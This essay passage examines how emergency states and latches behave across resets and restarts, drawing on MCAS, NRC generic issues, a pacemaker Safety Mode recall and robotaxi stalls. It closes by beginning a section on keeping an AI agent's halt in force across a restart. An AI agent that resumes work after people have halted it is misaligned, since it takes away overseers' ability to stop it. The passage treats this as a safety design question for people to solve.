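The 0.1 percent figure is too low if the tries aren't independent. Suppose 5 percent of transient faults come from a condition that outlasts all three tries, such as a temporary drop in gas pressure. If the first try still fails 10 percent of the time overall, about 5 percent of transient faults end in a lockout, 50 times as many as before. Waiting longer between tries can help because it gives the condition more time to pass.

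The exposures may not be independent either. If unburnt gas from one try is still in the burner at the next, the second ignition is more dangerous than the first. Running the complete start program reduces this risk because it blows air through the burner before lighting it.

Some burner controls also reset their retry count at each ordinary start-up. A burner that needs two tries every morning would then never lock out, even if its fault was slowly getting worse. A record of how often the control retries would reveal the problem.

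### The 737 MAX

The flight-control function MCAS on Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when an automatic system keeps activating despite a lasting fault. MCAS isn't an emergency state, but its designers had to make a similar decision about what must happen before it can act again.

MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) moves the horizontal stabilizer on an aircraft's tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, is high. The original version relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both accidents, a false high reading from one sensor activated MCAS.

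The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft after the second crash. According to FAA (2020), a pilot could stop MCAS from moving the nose down by using an electric trim switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS. If the sensor reading was still high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later, and this could happen every time the pilot used the switch.

Each command could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees from its current position, so the movements could add up until the pilots couldn't counter them with the control column alone. Trying again could not clear the fault on the Lion Air aircraft, because a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor.

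The reset rule resembled the wiring at North Anna, where pressing a button had effects the operator didn't intend. When a pilot used the trim switch to correct what MCAS had done, releasing the switch allowed MCAS to do it again.

Pilots could shut MCAS off completely with a pair of cutout switches. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the crash did this and landed safely. The FAA took this as a sign that an average crew could handle the failure, and after the first crash it ordered airlines to use a revised procedure. The second crash came four months later. The agency then required changes so that safe flight wouldn't depend on how quickly the crew carried out such a procedure.

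Boeing's repair didn't remove automatic re-arming, but it changed the conditions and added two ways for MCAS to shut itself off:

| Condition | What MCAS does now |
|---|---|
| It has acted once during a period of high angle of attack | Can't start a new activation until the angle has fallen well below the threshold |
| The two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time | Stays off for the rest of the flight |
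| The stabilizer has moved too far from its position at the first activation | Stays off for the rest of the flight |

Like the pendulum's rule, the first rule re-arms MCAS only when the reading is well clear of the limit. This would have prevented the repeated commands, because a sensor stuck on a high reading never meets that condition. A sensor that jumps between high and low readings could meet it repeatedly, so the other two rules are still useful. The stabilizer limit also addresses exposures that add up.

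MCAS shuts off after some sensor failures, but if the aircraft detects an electrical fault in one sensor's circuit, MCAS continues with the other sensor. If the remaining sensor then gave a false high reading on the same flight, MCAS could still issue one nose-down command of up to 2.5 degrees. The FAA accepted this because it considered a second, independent failure extremely improbable.

When the sensors disagree and MCAS shuts off, a general warning called Master Caution comes on, along with a light labeled SPEED TRIM FAIL. Pilots can clear the Master Caution by pressing a button, but the SPEED TRIM FAIL light stays on and MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight.

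## What reactor records show about resets and returning power

The three views differ partly over how often a reset or restart ends protection or sets equipment moving when nobody has asked for it. Few counts of such events exist, but US nuclear plants must report certain events to the NRC, and its staff have searched those reports and estimated the risks. Four of the NRC's "generic issues", safety questions that might affect many plants, concern resets and power. The agency closed all four without new requirements, although it had initially given one a high priority.

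### Pumps that don't restart

NRC staff described the oldest of these problems in November 1976, as the fourth of fifteen technical issues in a document called NUREG-0138. It needs a reset and a power failure, in that order. NRC's *Issue 17* gives the sequence:

1. A pipe breaks and the reactor loses coolant. The safety injection signal starts the emergency cooling pumps, which run on power from the outside grid. The plant's diesel generators also start, in case they are needed.
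2. From about two minutes into the accident, operators have to reset the signal. The pumps keep running.
3. The outside power fails and the pumps stop.
4. The diesel generators take over. A device called a load sequencer reconnects equipment to them in stages, because starting every large motor at once could overload them. It uses the safety injection signal to determine which equipment to start.
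5. The signal is now off, so in some plants the sequencer starts the equipment for an ordinary shutdown, and in others it starts nothing. The emergency pumps stay off until an operator restarts them.

Some plants might also fail to restart the cooling for the diesel generators themselves, which could then stop as well.

The actuation signal was the sequencer's only record of the accident. North Anna Unit 2 had the same defect in its spray pumps, and the reset test in Bulletin 80-06 would not reveal it.

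Forbidding the reset would cause other problems, because operators sometimes need to stop the high-pressure injection pumps. Left running, the pumps could fill the tank that controls the reactor's pressure and force a relief valve open. The NRC once considered prohibiting a reset in the first ten minutes, but its staff later found the basis for that figure unclear.

By 1980 the NRC staff believed that all operating plants had dealt with the problem. That September, the agency received a report of a test at San Onofre 1. Operators there were supposed to block the safety injection signal once injection had started. The test showed that if outside power failed after they had blocked the signal, the sequencer could not automatically put the injection pumps back on the diesel generators. A later test at the same plant found three valves that moved on reset. According to the NRC's *Issue 26*, the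 staff concluded that something had gone wrong in the process for resolving the problem. The agency then dealt with the problem as part of Issue 17.

### Two chances in a billion

To decide whether Issue 17 deserved more work, the NRC multiplied three estimates. It took the chance of a serious coolant leak as 1 in 1,000 per reactor per year, and the chance of outside power failing by coincidence in the first hour as 2 in 100,000. It then assumed a 1 in 10 chance that an improper reset would leave the emergency pumps without power:

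10⁻³ × (2 × 10⁻⁵) × 10⁻¹ = 2 × 10⁻⁹ per reactor per year

The agency measured the harm in man-rem, a unit of collective radiation dose. If 1,000 people each receive one rem, their collective dose is 1,000 man-rem. It estimated 2 million man-rem per accident, which across 43 plants with 30 years left to run gives:

(2 × 10⁻⁹) × (2 × 10⁶) × 43 × 30 = 5.16 man-rem

New procedures and training would cost about $660,000 per plant, or $28.4 million for all 43. That is about $5.5 million per man-rem avoided, and the NRC dropped the issue. It also expected every plant to have new emergency procedures by mid-1984, based on guidelines that included restoring the accident equipment after a loss of power. The NRC therefore relied on operators to restore the equipment and did not require plants to change the circuits.

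The 1 in 10 figure is odd because the procedures required the reset. If the reset always happens and always leaves the pumps off, the risk is ten times higher, but preventing it still costs about $550,000 per man-rem avoided. Other assumptions made the risk look larger than it probably was. For example, the NRC did not count the chance that operators would restart the pumps by hand.

A more serious weakness is that the calculation treats the power failure as a coincidence.

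### Surry, where power fails before the reset

In May 1989, Virginia Electric and Power Company reported a different fault at its Surry plant. The fault was dangerous if outside power failed after the emergency pumps started but before anyone reset the signal. According to NRC's *Information Notice No. 93-17, Revision 1* (1994), the designers had considered only a leak and a power failure at the same moment. The NRC had not normally required plants to analyze any other timing, and it found that other plants might have similar faults.

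| When outside power fails | Safety injection signal | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| At the same moment as the leak | On | The sequencer starts the pumps in stages on the diesel generators, as designed |
| After the pumps start, before a reset | On | At some plants, the diesel generators have to restart all the running pumps at once |
| After a reset | Off | The emergency pumps don't restart |

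The problem in the second row arises because the pumps' circuit breakers stay closed when the power fails, so every pump that was running tries to restart as soon as a diesel generator connects. If the power fails within a few seconds of the signal, few pumps have started and no harm follows. If it fails 30 seconds or more after the signal, the combined load could stop or damage the generator. The order to run survives the power failure without the staged start that made it safe. A controller that restores its emergency state after a restart could have the same fault if it reissues all its commands at once.

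Plants that do open the breakers and restart in stages can run into other trouble. *Evaluation of LOCA With Delayed Loop and Loop With Delayed LOCA Accident* (Martinez-Guridi, Samanta and colleagues, 1997), a study for the NRC, describes how a breaker can lock itself out. An "anti-pump" circuit protects the breaker by stopping it from opening and closing repeatedly when it receives both commands together. With some designs and timings, the circuit also blocks a breaker that closes, opens and is then told to close again in quick succession, so the pump doesn't start. This block is also a latch, because it lasts until someone removes the closing command or cuts power to the circuit, and operators probably wouldn't know this. Backup pumps usually start at the same times as the main ones, so both could be blocked together.

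The sequencer's timers can cause a similar failure. If they can't reset in the middle of an interrupted start, the sequencer may stop working and never start the remaining equipment.

An industry group objected to the first version of the notice in 1993, arguing that the NRC had already settled the matter in Issue 17. The NRC replied that the two sequences were different. It clarified in a revised notice that it was not requiring any action, but it also opened a new generic issue, number 171.

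### When the accident causes the power failure

A leak can cause a loss of outside power. The reactor shuts down, so its generator stops supplying the grid, and the grid's voltage may fall. Many plants also run their own equipment from that generator and have to switch to an outside supply, and the switch can fail. The emergency pumps then add a large load.

Serious leaks are too rare to show how often this happens, so Martinez-Guridi and colleagues used automatic reactor shutdowns and starts of the emergency cooling system from 1984 to 1993 as substitutes. In a pressurized-water reactor, high pressure keeps the water in the core from boiling, while in a boiling-water reactor it boils there.

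| | Pressurized-water reactors | Boiling-water reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic shutdowns | 1,804 | 813 |
| Shutdowns that led to a loss of outside power | 7 | 3 |
| Emergency cooling starts | 100 | 18 |
| Starts counted as leading to a loss | 1 | 1 |
| Estimated chance of a loss after a leak | 1.4% | 6.0% |
| 5th to 95th percentile limits | 0.27% to 5.5% | 0.45% to 25% |

The estimated chance is the sum of the two rates. The new estimates were about 70 and 300 times higher than the usual figure of about 0.02 percent for a coincidental power failure in the day after a leak. This is good evidence that engineers shouldn't treat the emergency and the loss of power as independent.

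The exact figures are much less certain. Martinez-Guridi and colleagues counted partial losses of outside power as well as complete ones. Most of the boiling-water estimate comes from one event at the River Bend plant, and they acknowledged that the emergency pumps may not have caused that power loss. Without the River Bend event, the estimate falls to about 0.4 percent. An average could also be badly wrong for a particular plant. For example, the voltage at Palo Verde's connection to the grid was low for a significant part of its operating time until the plant introduced controls to prevent this.

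The NRC later found that nuclear plants lost outside power less often in 1997–2001 than in 1985–1996, but the outages lasted longer on average.

The new estimate also affects Issue 17. In the five events whose reports gave the timing directly, the power failed between 34 seconds and five minutes after the triggering event. Operators may reset the signal from about two minutes, so some of these failures could come after a reset. If they all did, replacing the 2 in 100,000 in the Issue 17 calculation with 1.4 percent would raise the risk 700 times and lower the cost from $5.5 million to about $7,900 per man-rem. The true cost is higher, because many of the failures would come before any reset, but $5.5 million was probably much too high.

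### From high priority to no action

The NRC's first estimates in *Issue 171* put the chance of core damage between 8 in a million and 5.5 in 1,000 per reactor per year, depending mainly on how likely a leak was to cut off outside power. The staff assumed that in half of these power failures, a diesel generator would connect out of step with motors that were still spinning, wrecking the generator and the pumps. They also treated every plant as having the worst design, although they thought probably no more than 10 to 20 percent did. Repairs would cost between $12 and $231 per man-rem avoided, and the issue received a high priority in June 1995.

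Martinez-Guridi and colleagues modeled more kinds of failure and got lower figures. The added chance of core damage was between 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per year for pressurized-water reactors, and between 6.1 × 10⁻⁷ and 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ for boiling-water reactors. The safest designs disconnect the pumps when the power fails and restart them in a suitable sequence, while the worst leave everything connected and start it all at once. The worst pressurized-water design would add about twice the risk that an earlier study had estimated for core damage from all internal causes at Sequoyah, a pressurized-water plant in Tennessee, which was 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

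Overloaded generators and locked-out breakers accounted for most of the risk. If a breaker lockout was certain, the risk for the safest pressurized-water design rose 13-fold, to 3.6 × 10⁻⁵. The researchers had to use engineering judgment for many of these inputs, including the chance of a lockout.

They also estimated whether operators could recover in time:

| Task | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Restart an overloaded generator and reconnect the pumps | 25 minutes |
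| Clear locked-out breakers and reconnect the pumps | 40 minutes |

After a large leak, the water level would fall below the top of the core in about two minutes, and after a medium leak in about 16. In either case, operators would not have time to restore an overloaded generator or clear the breakers. After a small leak, they would have about three hours. The researchers gave them a 5 percent chance of failing to restore the generator in that time, but assumed they would always fail to clear the breakers, presumably because the task was unfamiliar. Trained operators are therefore a much better safeguard against a slow accident than a fast one.

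The NRC closed the issue in December 1998 with no new requirements, because it judged the risk to be far smaller than it had first thought. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel that reviews the agency's work, gives a further reason in its letter *Reprioritization and Proposed Resolution of Generic Safety Issue-171* (1998). The new risk estimates for some designs were still high enough to justify a high priority, but the staff had telephoned a limited number of plants, read the safety analysis reports of 20, and concluded that the electrical designs at these plants were adequate.

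The committee agreed with closing the issue but was "disappointed" with the quality of the staff's assessments. It asked the NRC to make sure no plant had one of the dangerous designs. That request seems reasonable, because a safety analysis report can be wrong about the equipment, as Beaver Valley's was about resets.

### When power returns to instruments

Three events at boiling-water reactors prompted Issue 160, which concerned equipment that moves when power returns. In each event, safety equipment started unexpectedly after Rosemount instruments lost and regained power. The NRC warned plants about this in Information Notice 90-22 in March 1990. Plants often connect safety instruments to interruptible power supplies because the instruments fail safe when they lose power. Designers may have given less thought to what the instruments do when power returns.

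The NRC's main worry was that a valve between the reactor's high-pressure coolant and a low-pressure pipe might open and burst the pipe. It was also concerned about excess pressure in a cold reactor vessel. For NRC's *Issue 160*, staff looked for other cases in a database of more than 35,000 event reports filed after 1980. They found 198 events in which pumps or valves had operated spuriously around a loss and return of power, but in only eight of these did the return of power set off the movement:

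| Effect | Events |
|---|---|
| Main steam isolation valves opened or closed | 2 |
| Reactor shut down | 1 |
| Decay heat cooler outside its license limits | 1 |
| Suction valve for removing residual heat closed | 1 |
| Safety features actuated | 1 |
| Safety injection partly actuated | 1 |
| Accumulator valve opened during shutdown | 1 |

In six of the eight cases, the systems worked as designed, and the plants responded by correcting their test or maintenance procedures. In the seventh, an electronic component had probably failed before the power was lost, and its first replacement was also faulty. The eighth came from a false pressure reading when staff interrupted the power while switching equipment between supplies. None of the eight came close to a serious accident.

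The six cases in which the equipment worked as designed are the most relevant here. Nothing was broken, so no repair would have prevented them. The people doing the test or maintenance hadn't allowed for how the equipment would behave when power returned, whether or not anyone had specified that behavior.

The search also missed the three events that had prompted the issue. The NRC suggested that this was because excess voltage had caused them, rather than a loss and return of power. That may be correct, but the omission shows that such a search can miss relevant events if the reports classify them differently. The agency used those three events in about 600 reactor-years to estimate a rate of 5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, or one event every 200 years at a given reactor.

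### Why the NRC dropped Issue 160

The agency concluded that unwanted valve openings on the return of power added almost nothing to the risk of a burst pipe, about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year. Two further valves would normally hold back the pressure, and many plants either kept the outer valve open or opened it regularly anyway. That left excess pressure in a cold vessel, at 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year. For 111 plants with an average of 24.2 years left, and 4.5 million man-rem per accident, the possible benefit was:

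(3.5 × 10⁻⁷) × 111 × 24.2 × (4.5 × 10⁶) ≈ 4,230 man-rem

New equipment and labor would cost the industry about $45 million and the NRC $1.4 million:

$46,400,000 ÷ 4,230 man-rem ≈ $11,000 per man-rem

This is roughly 50 times the highest figure for Issue 171. The benefit estimate also favored the repair by assuming it would eliminate all the remaining risk of excess pressure, whatever the cause, and by including 37 boiling-water reactors that weren't at risk of this kind of accident. Without those reactors, the estimated benefit falls to about 2,900 man-rem.

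Workers would also have to install and inspect the new equipment in radioactive areas. The NRC estimated their collective dose at 7,100 man-rem, more than the public would be spared. Its figure for inspections, 6,100 man-rem, looks too low, because 30 hours a year at 0.1 rem an hour over 2,690 reactor-years comes to about 8,100. Dropping the issue therefore looks sound for these plants, but much of the reason is specific to them, since a software update to a controller in an ordinary factory exposes nobody to radiation and may cost very little.

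### Applying the counts to other controllers

The eight events found in the Issue 160 search can't give a failure rate for returning power, because nobody counted how many times power returned without incident. Plants also report only events that meet the NRC's criteria, so some harmless movements probably never reached the database. The search looked for equipment that operated when it shouldn't have, so it may have missed equipment that silently failed to return to its emergency state.

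Wiring faults can also be common without causing many events. Duane Arnold had at least 21 devices to repair, and its engineers found them by reading drawings. A faulty circuit does no harm until a real emergency and a reset happen together. Reactors seldom have emergencies: the study for Issue 171 counted 118 emergency cooling starts in about 733 reactor-years, or roughly one every six years per reactor. A software controller that trips weekly and restarts monthly would expose the same fault far more often.

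Reactors of that period mostly used relays, which don't crash or install updates, and trained operators were always on duty with written procedures. A controller without those advantages could do worse, though it could do better if it stores a record of the emergency.

The study for Issue 171 also left out many power losses in which an electrical fault had first shut down the reactor. This was correct for a study of leaks, but it makes the 1.4 percent figure of little use for estimating how often a single fault both trips a machine and restarts its controller.

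Operating records cannot confirm the very small probabilities that led the NRC to drop Issue 17. If an accident never happens in 733 reactor-years, the statistical rule of three puts its probability below about 1 in 240 per reactor-year (3 ÷ 733), with 95 percent confidence. The NRC's estimate of 2 in a billion is about two million times lower, and it depends on whether the NRC was right to multiply its three probabilities as if they were independent.

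## When the held state is itself the danger

Most of the reactor faults under Bulletin 80-06 ended protection too early. A latch can also do harm while working as designed, because its design relies on the emergency state staying safer than the alternatives for as long as it lasts. Conditions may change while the latch holds, and the person who could end the emergency state may take too long to arrive.

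### Pumps that run until they break

Emergency pumps, valve motors and diesel generators have protective devices that switch them off when they develop a fault. This saves an expensive machine during a routine test, but during an accident it could stop a pump that is cooling the reactor, often because of a false alarm. An emergency actuation signal therefore overrides many of these devices. The fault still sets off an alarm in the control room, but the machine keeps running.

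In December 1984, an internal NRC memorandum questioned this practice. A machine left running with a real fault might destroy itself, whereas operators might have time to correct the fault and restart the machine if its protective device stopped it. The agency took up the question as *Issue 110*, together with a concern about equipment that operators must reset after a trip before they can restart it. An accident might make the reset control dangerous or impossible to reach.

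The override leaves a few "essential" devices active, mainly those that prevent rapid destruction:

| Equipment | Faults that still stop it in an emergency | Faults that may only raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel generator | Low oil pressure, overspeed, major electrical fault in the windings | Up to nine, including hot cooling water |
| Pump | Electrical ground fault or overload, overspeed | A few others |
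| Motor-operated valve | Excess torque, end of travel | Overheated motor |

NRC guidance allows a plant to bypass a device only if operators would have enough time to respond to the alarm.

NRC staff estimated what would happen if every device stayed active. They modeled a simplified plant with two sets of safety injection pumps, two diesel generators and three emergency feedwater pumps, and assumed that equipment would stop two or five times as often as it does now.

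| | Present design | Twice as many stops | Five times as many stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators can restart it in a few minutes | 80% | 90% | 96% |
| Restart takes a moderate time | 15% | 7.5% | 3% |
| Restart takes a long time | 5% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Chance of core damage per emergency actuation | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

For every 100 stops under the present design, the middle column has 200, of which 180 are short, 15 moderate and 5 long. The last column has 480 short stops, and again 15 moderate and 5 long. By using these figures, the staff assumed that the extra devices would add short stops without preventing any long ones, so their model could only show an increase in risk.

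The NRC acknowledged that it had left out this benefit. Its better argument was that false trips were more common than valid ones, according to operating statistics. It also reasoned that a short interruption early in an accident, when reactor conditions are changing quickly, is probably worse than a longer one later. This seems sound for a plant with duplicate pumps and operators watching the alarms, but it is much less convincing for an unattended machine with no backup.

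On resets, the NRC relied on existing rules, which require that operators can readily reset safety systems, usually from the control room. Some equipment also resets itself. For example, a high-pressure injection pump that trips on low voltage restarts once the diesel generator takes over. The NRC dropped the whole issue without requiring plants to check where their reset controls were. That is the weaker part of its decision, since Bulletin 80-06 had shown that plants don't always match the rules.

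### A pacemaker mode that nobody can reverse

A pacemaker sends small electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly. Boston Scientific's ACCOLADE family of pacemakers has a Safety Mode that provides basic pacing after repeated failures, defined as three internal resets within 48 hours. Like the burner controls that lock out after a few tries, the pacemaker restarts a limited number of times and then makes no further attempt to return to normal operation.

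Unlike a burner control, which a technician can reset, a pacemaker cannot leave Safety Mode, so release(t) in the latch formula is always 0. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Pacemaker Recall* warns that surgeons must remove and replace a device that has entered this mode.

Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2024) traced an unexpected number of Safety Mode events to the battery. Variations in assembly had left too much lithium salt in some batteries, which raised their impedance (their internal opposition to current). In simplified form, the voltage a battery delivers is:

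V = V₀ − I × Z

V₀ is the voltage with no load, I is the current and Z is the impedance. The pacemaker's radio, which sends data to clinics and home monitors, needs more power than anything else in the device. When Z is high, turning on the radio can pull V below the minimum. The pacemaker then resets, which interrupts the radio session and lets the voltage recover. But if this happens three times in 48 hours, the device enters Safety Mode permanently.

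About 70 percent of the events happened while clinic staff were reading data from the device. A patient could therefore arrive for a check-up with a pacemaker that was pacing normally and leave needing an operation. The trigger rule counts resets regardless of cause. Three resets might mean the main electronics are failing, and then a simple fixed mode is a sensible fallback. In these events, however, the device could have kept pacing normally with its radio off.

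### Why basic pacing can be dangerous

Safety Mode paces at a fixed 72.5 beats per minute, and nobody can adjust its settings to suit the patient. It still withholds a pulse when it detects a natural heartbeat. It detects heartbeats by measuring the voltage between the tip of the wire in the heart and the pacemaker's metal case, an arrangement called unipolar sensing.

*A Fortuitous Syncope* (Salukhe, Wright and colleagues, 2008), a case report on a related device, gives the distance between the tip and the case as about 100 to 150 millimeters. At that distance, the device can also pick up signals from other muscles. If it registers signals from the chest muscles as a heartbeat, it withholds the pulse. A patient whose heart can keep its own rhythm may come to no harm, but one who depends on the pacemaker may faint or die. Doctors can't reliably predict who is at risk by asking patients to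 tense their muscles.

Other patients need the pacemaker to coordinate the heart's chambers, which Safety Mode may not do well enough. Safety Mode also sends strong pulses that drain the battery faster, so the usual three-month reserve for arranging a replacement may run out early. The replacement operation is also risky because electrical surgical tools can make the device withhold pulses, and pacing stops when the surgeon lifts the case out of the body, since the case is part of the circuit.

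The December 2024 notice covered about 203,000 devices, with 697 confirmed malfunctions and two deaths. By August 2025, Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2025) reported 1,360 Safety Mode events among some 1.84 million devices distributed worldwide, or about 1 in 1,350. Among the original 203,000, the rate was about 1 in 190. The company also cited a study by Caughron, Dhruva and Raitt, who found major complications in 52 percent of at-risk patients whose pacemakers entered Safety Mode.

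FDA's *Pacemaker Correction* says that Boston Scientific had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the problem as of March 18, 2026. The injuries probably include many early replacement operations, which the company describes as the most common outcome. The deaths show that the fallback can kill. Judging whether patients would be better off without it would also require a count of the patients whom Safety Mode has kept alive after a genuine failure, which the company's notices don't include.

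### Turning off the radio instead

At first, Boston Scientific advised doctors to replace affected devices early in at-risk patients, once the battery had four years or less left. In August 2025, it released software that tests the battery every day with short bursts of radio use. If the impedance is rising, the software alerts the clinic. If the impedance rises further, the software switches off the wireless link before repeated resets can trigger Safety Mode. The patient loses remote monitoring but keeps normal pacing. The company then stopped recommending preventive replacement for patients with the new software.

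In September, Boston Scientific described faults in the new safeguard in another *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2025). The software left some automatic radio wake-ups running, and these could still trigger Safety Mode. A nearby magnet could also interfere with the battery test, causing a healthy device to turn off its wireless link.

Boston Scientific's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026) announced a further update that fixes both faults. But in two groups of longer-life models, each device has a 7.6 percent chance of needing early replacement because the software has disabled the wireless link. The affected devices lose about 11 percent of their expected life on average. The updates make Safety Mode less likely but don't let a device exit it, and clinic staff can still trigger it in some patients by reading the device with a wand held close to the body.

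### Stopped in San Francisco

A car's usual emergency state is a standstill. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at intersections for an answer.

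The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, based on Waymo's data. Just over 800 cars entered the area, so some stopped more than once. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that the count includes only stops of at least two minutes.

People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. A city employee who called Waymo's hotline for emergency services spent 53 minutes on hold. The dark traffic signals would have caused heavy congestion anyway, so the cars caused only part of the disruption.

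Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. If n cars stop at once, each request takes m minutes and c assistants are working, the last car waits about:

T = n × m / c

Suppose an assistant takes two minutes to answer each request. If 350 cars stop together and all 70 assistants are on duty, the last answer comes after ten minutes, by which time some of the first cars may have stopped again at the next dark signal. Staffing that is ample when cars stop for unrelated reasons can be far too small when one problem stops many of them at once. The NRC made a similar mistake in Issue 17 when it treated a power failure as independent of the accident.

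Smith, a legal scholar, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the cars were blocking others, so assistants might also have to free the cars in their queue in a particular order. Smith has argued for years that a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, needs a minimum standard. Smith suggests that if a car simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, it arguably shouldn't count as able to drive without human backup.

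Waymo paused its service that evening and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. It has since been giving the cars more information about power cuts so they can cross dark intersections more decisively.

A stop in fast traffic can endanger the passengers as well. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, China, because of what police called a system failure. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that some were in the middle lanes of ring roads. Passengers could open the doors, but some were reluctant to step out into heavy traffic, according to GDN Online. Police reported no injuries, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes videos of other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars from behind.

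### The Cruise collision

The best-known argument for staying put also comes from San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped and then moved off again with her underneath. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the sequence from the investigators' reports:

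| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | Front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 | Car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | Car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and can see and hear what is happening |
| 5.8 | Car detects wheel slip and begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | Car stops for good |

The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It could have gone as far as 100 feet, but its wheels slipped against her body, and the software recognized the slipping as a problem with the car's movement.

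Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the software either pulled the car over or kept it in place, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over. The car had stopped for only a twentieth of a second before it moved again because an automatic test gave the wrong result.

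Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles because of this fault. It recalled the software on 950 vehicles and changed it so that a car would remain stationary in the same circumstances.

Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote help after a collision, even if it blocks traffic. The timeline supports this, because if the car had waited five seconds, a person would have connected to it remotely before it moved. Koopman also suggests that earlier criticism of stranded Cruise cars may have encouraged the company to move its cars out of the way quickly. Two years later, Waymo's cars drew the same criticism. The two companies adopted opposite remedies, each reasonable for the incident that prompted it.

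### The UN rule for automated lane keeping

Cars that still have a driver can use a stricter rule, because the driver is there to release them. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The driver can do other things but must take over when the system signals them to.

The regulation treats two maneuvers differently:

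| | Emergency maneuver | Minimum risk maneuver |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | A collision is imminent | The driver hasn't responded to a request to take over, or there is a severe failure |
| Purpose | Avoid the collision or make it less severe | Minimize risks in traffic, for example by stopping |
| Afterwards | After swerving within its lane, the car aims to resume a stable position | The car must not move off from a standstill without manual input |

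A car that has braked or swerved to avoid a collision may have nothing wrong with it, and a sudden permanent stop could cause another collision. But if the driver has stopped responding, the maneuver doesn't solve the problem. The car's hazard lights must also stay on until someone turns them off. The system can drive again only if its usual conditions are also met: the driver must be in the seat, belted and available, and there must be no fault that affects safe operation.

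The 2021 text also requires the car to come to a standstill after a detectable collision. The Cruise car in San Francisco did stop, so that clause alone would not have helped. The useful part would have been the requirement for manual input before the car moved again. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) changed the collision clause so that the system must respond to any collision that requires a response under national traffic rules and that a careful driver would notice, and must then ask the driver to take over.

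The amended regulation also raises the top speed from 60 to 130 kilometers per hour. Stopping in the car's own lane is far more dangerous at that speed, and the new text allows the car to change lanes during a minimum risk maneuver and stop elsewhere, such as on the hard shoulder. If the driver is unconscious, the car may remain stopped for some time.

### How long to wait, and what to allow meanwhile

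A rough comparison shows when holding is worthwhile. Let w be the harm done by each minute of waiting and T the time until a person can decide. Let p be the chance that moving without a person's approval is a mistake, and H the harm if it is. Assuming that the person would decide correctly, holding is better if:

w × T < p × H

The longest wait worth accepting is therefore pH/w. The figures below are invented, with H set at 10,000 units of harm.

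| Situation | w per minute | p | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at a dark traffic light | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 minute |
| The same, with an ambulance behind | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 6 seconds |
| Stopped after hitting something | 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 minutes |

The car is in the same position in all three rows. The reason it stopped determines p, and the traffic around it determines w, so w can change while the car waits. A controller that stores only the fact that it is in its emergency state can't distinguish these cases. If it restarts after a collision, it also needs a record of why it stopped, or it may treat the collision as a dark traffic light and pull over.

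A limited release can shorten the wait by allowing one action while the rest of the emergency state stays in force. Waymo did this when it told its cars to park without returning them to service. Reactor operators do it when they switch off one damaged pump and leave the others running. The NRC accepted something similar in advance for the spray-additive valves at Point Beach.

But Cruise's pullover was also a limited action, and it still caused severe injuries. Keeping it short and slow didn't help because the pedestrian was under the car. Koopman would allow a vehicle to move only when the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under it, is unambiguous. A car that can't establish this needs a person to look before it moves even a short distance.

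For the pacemakers, a limited release might let a doctor restore the patient's normal settings while keeping the radio off. This would be safe only if the battery had caused the resets. If the main electronics were failing, normal pacing would depend on the same electronics that Safety Mode is meant to avoid. The doctor would need a test that can distinguish the two causes on a device already in Safety Mode, without drawing enough power to reset it again.

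## Halting AI agents so that a restart does not undo it

An AI agent that someone has halted may resume work when its computer restarts, whereas a pacemaker that enters Safety Mode can never leave it. Whether the agent's halt, which is its emergency state, survives a restart depends mostly on where people have put it.

### Learned controllers and language-model agents

A *learned controller* is a trained model that drives equipment. It is usually a neural network, like the ones that balanced the pendulum and steered the rover. Its commands reach the motors through a few wires, so an engineer can install an ordinary safety relay that cuts the motors' power until someone resets it. A restart erases the controller's recent sensor history and reloads its weights, the numbers it learned in training, but doesn't close the relay, so the machine still can't move even if the network restarts with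 the same fault.

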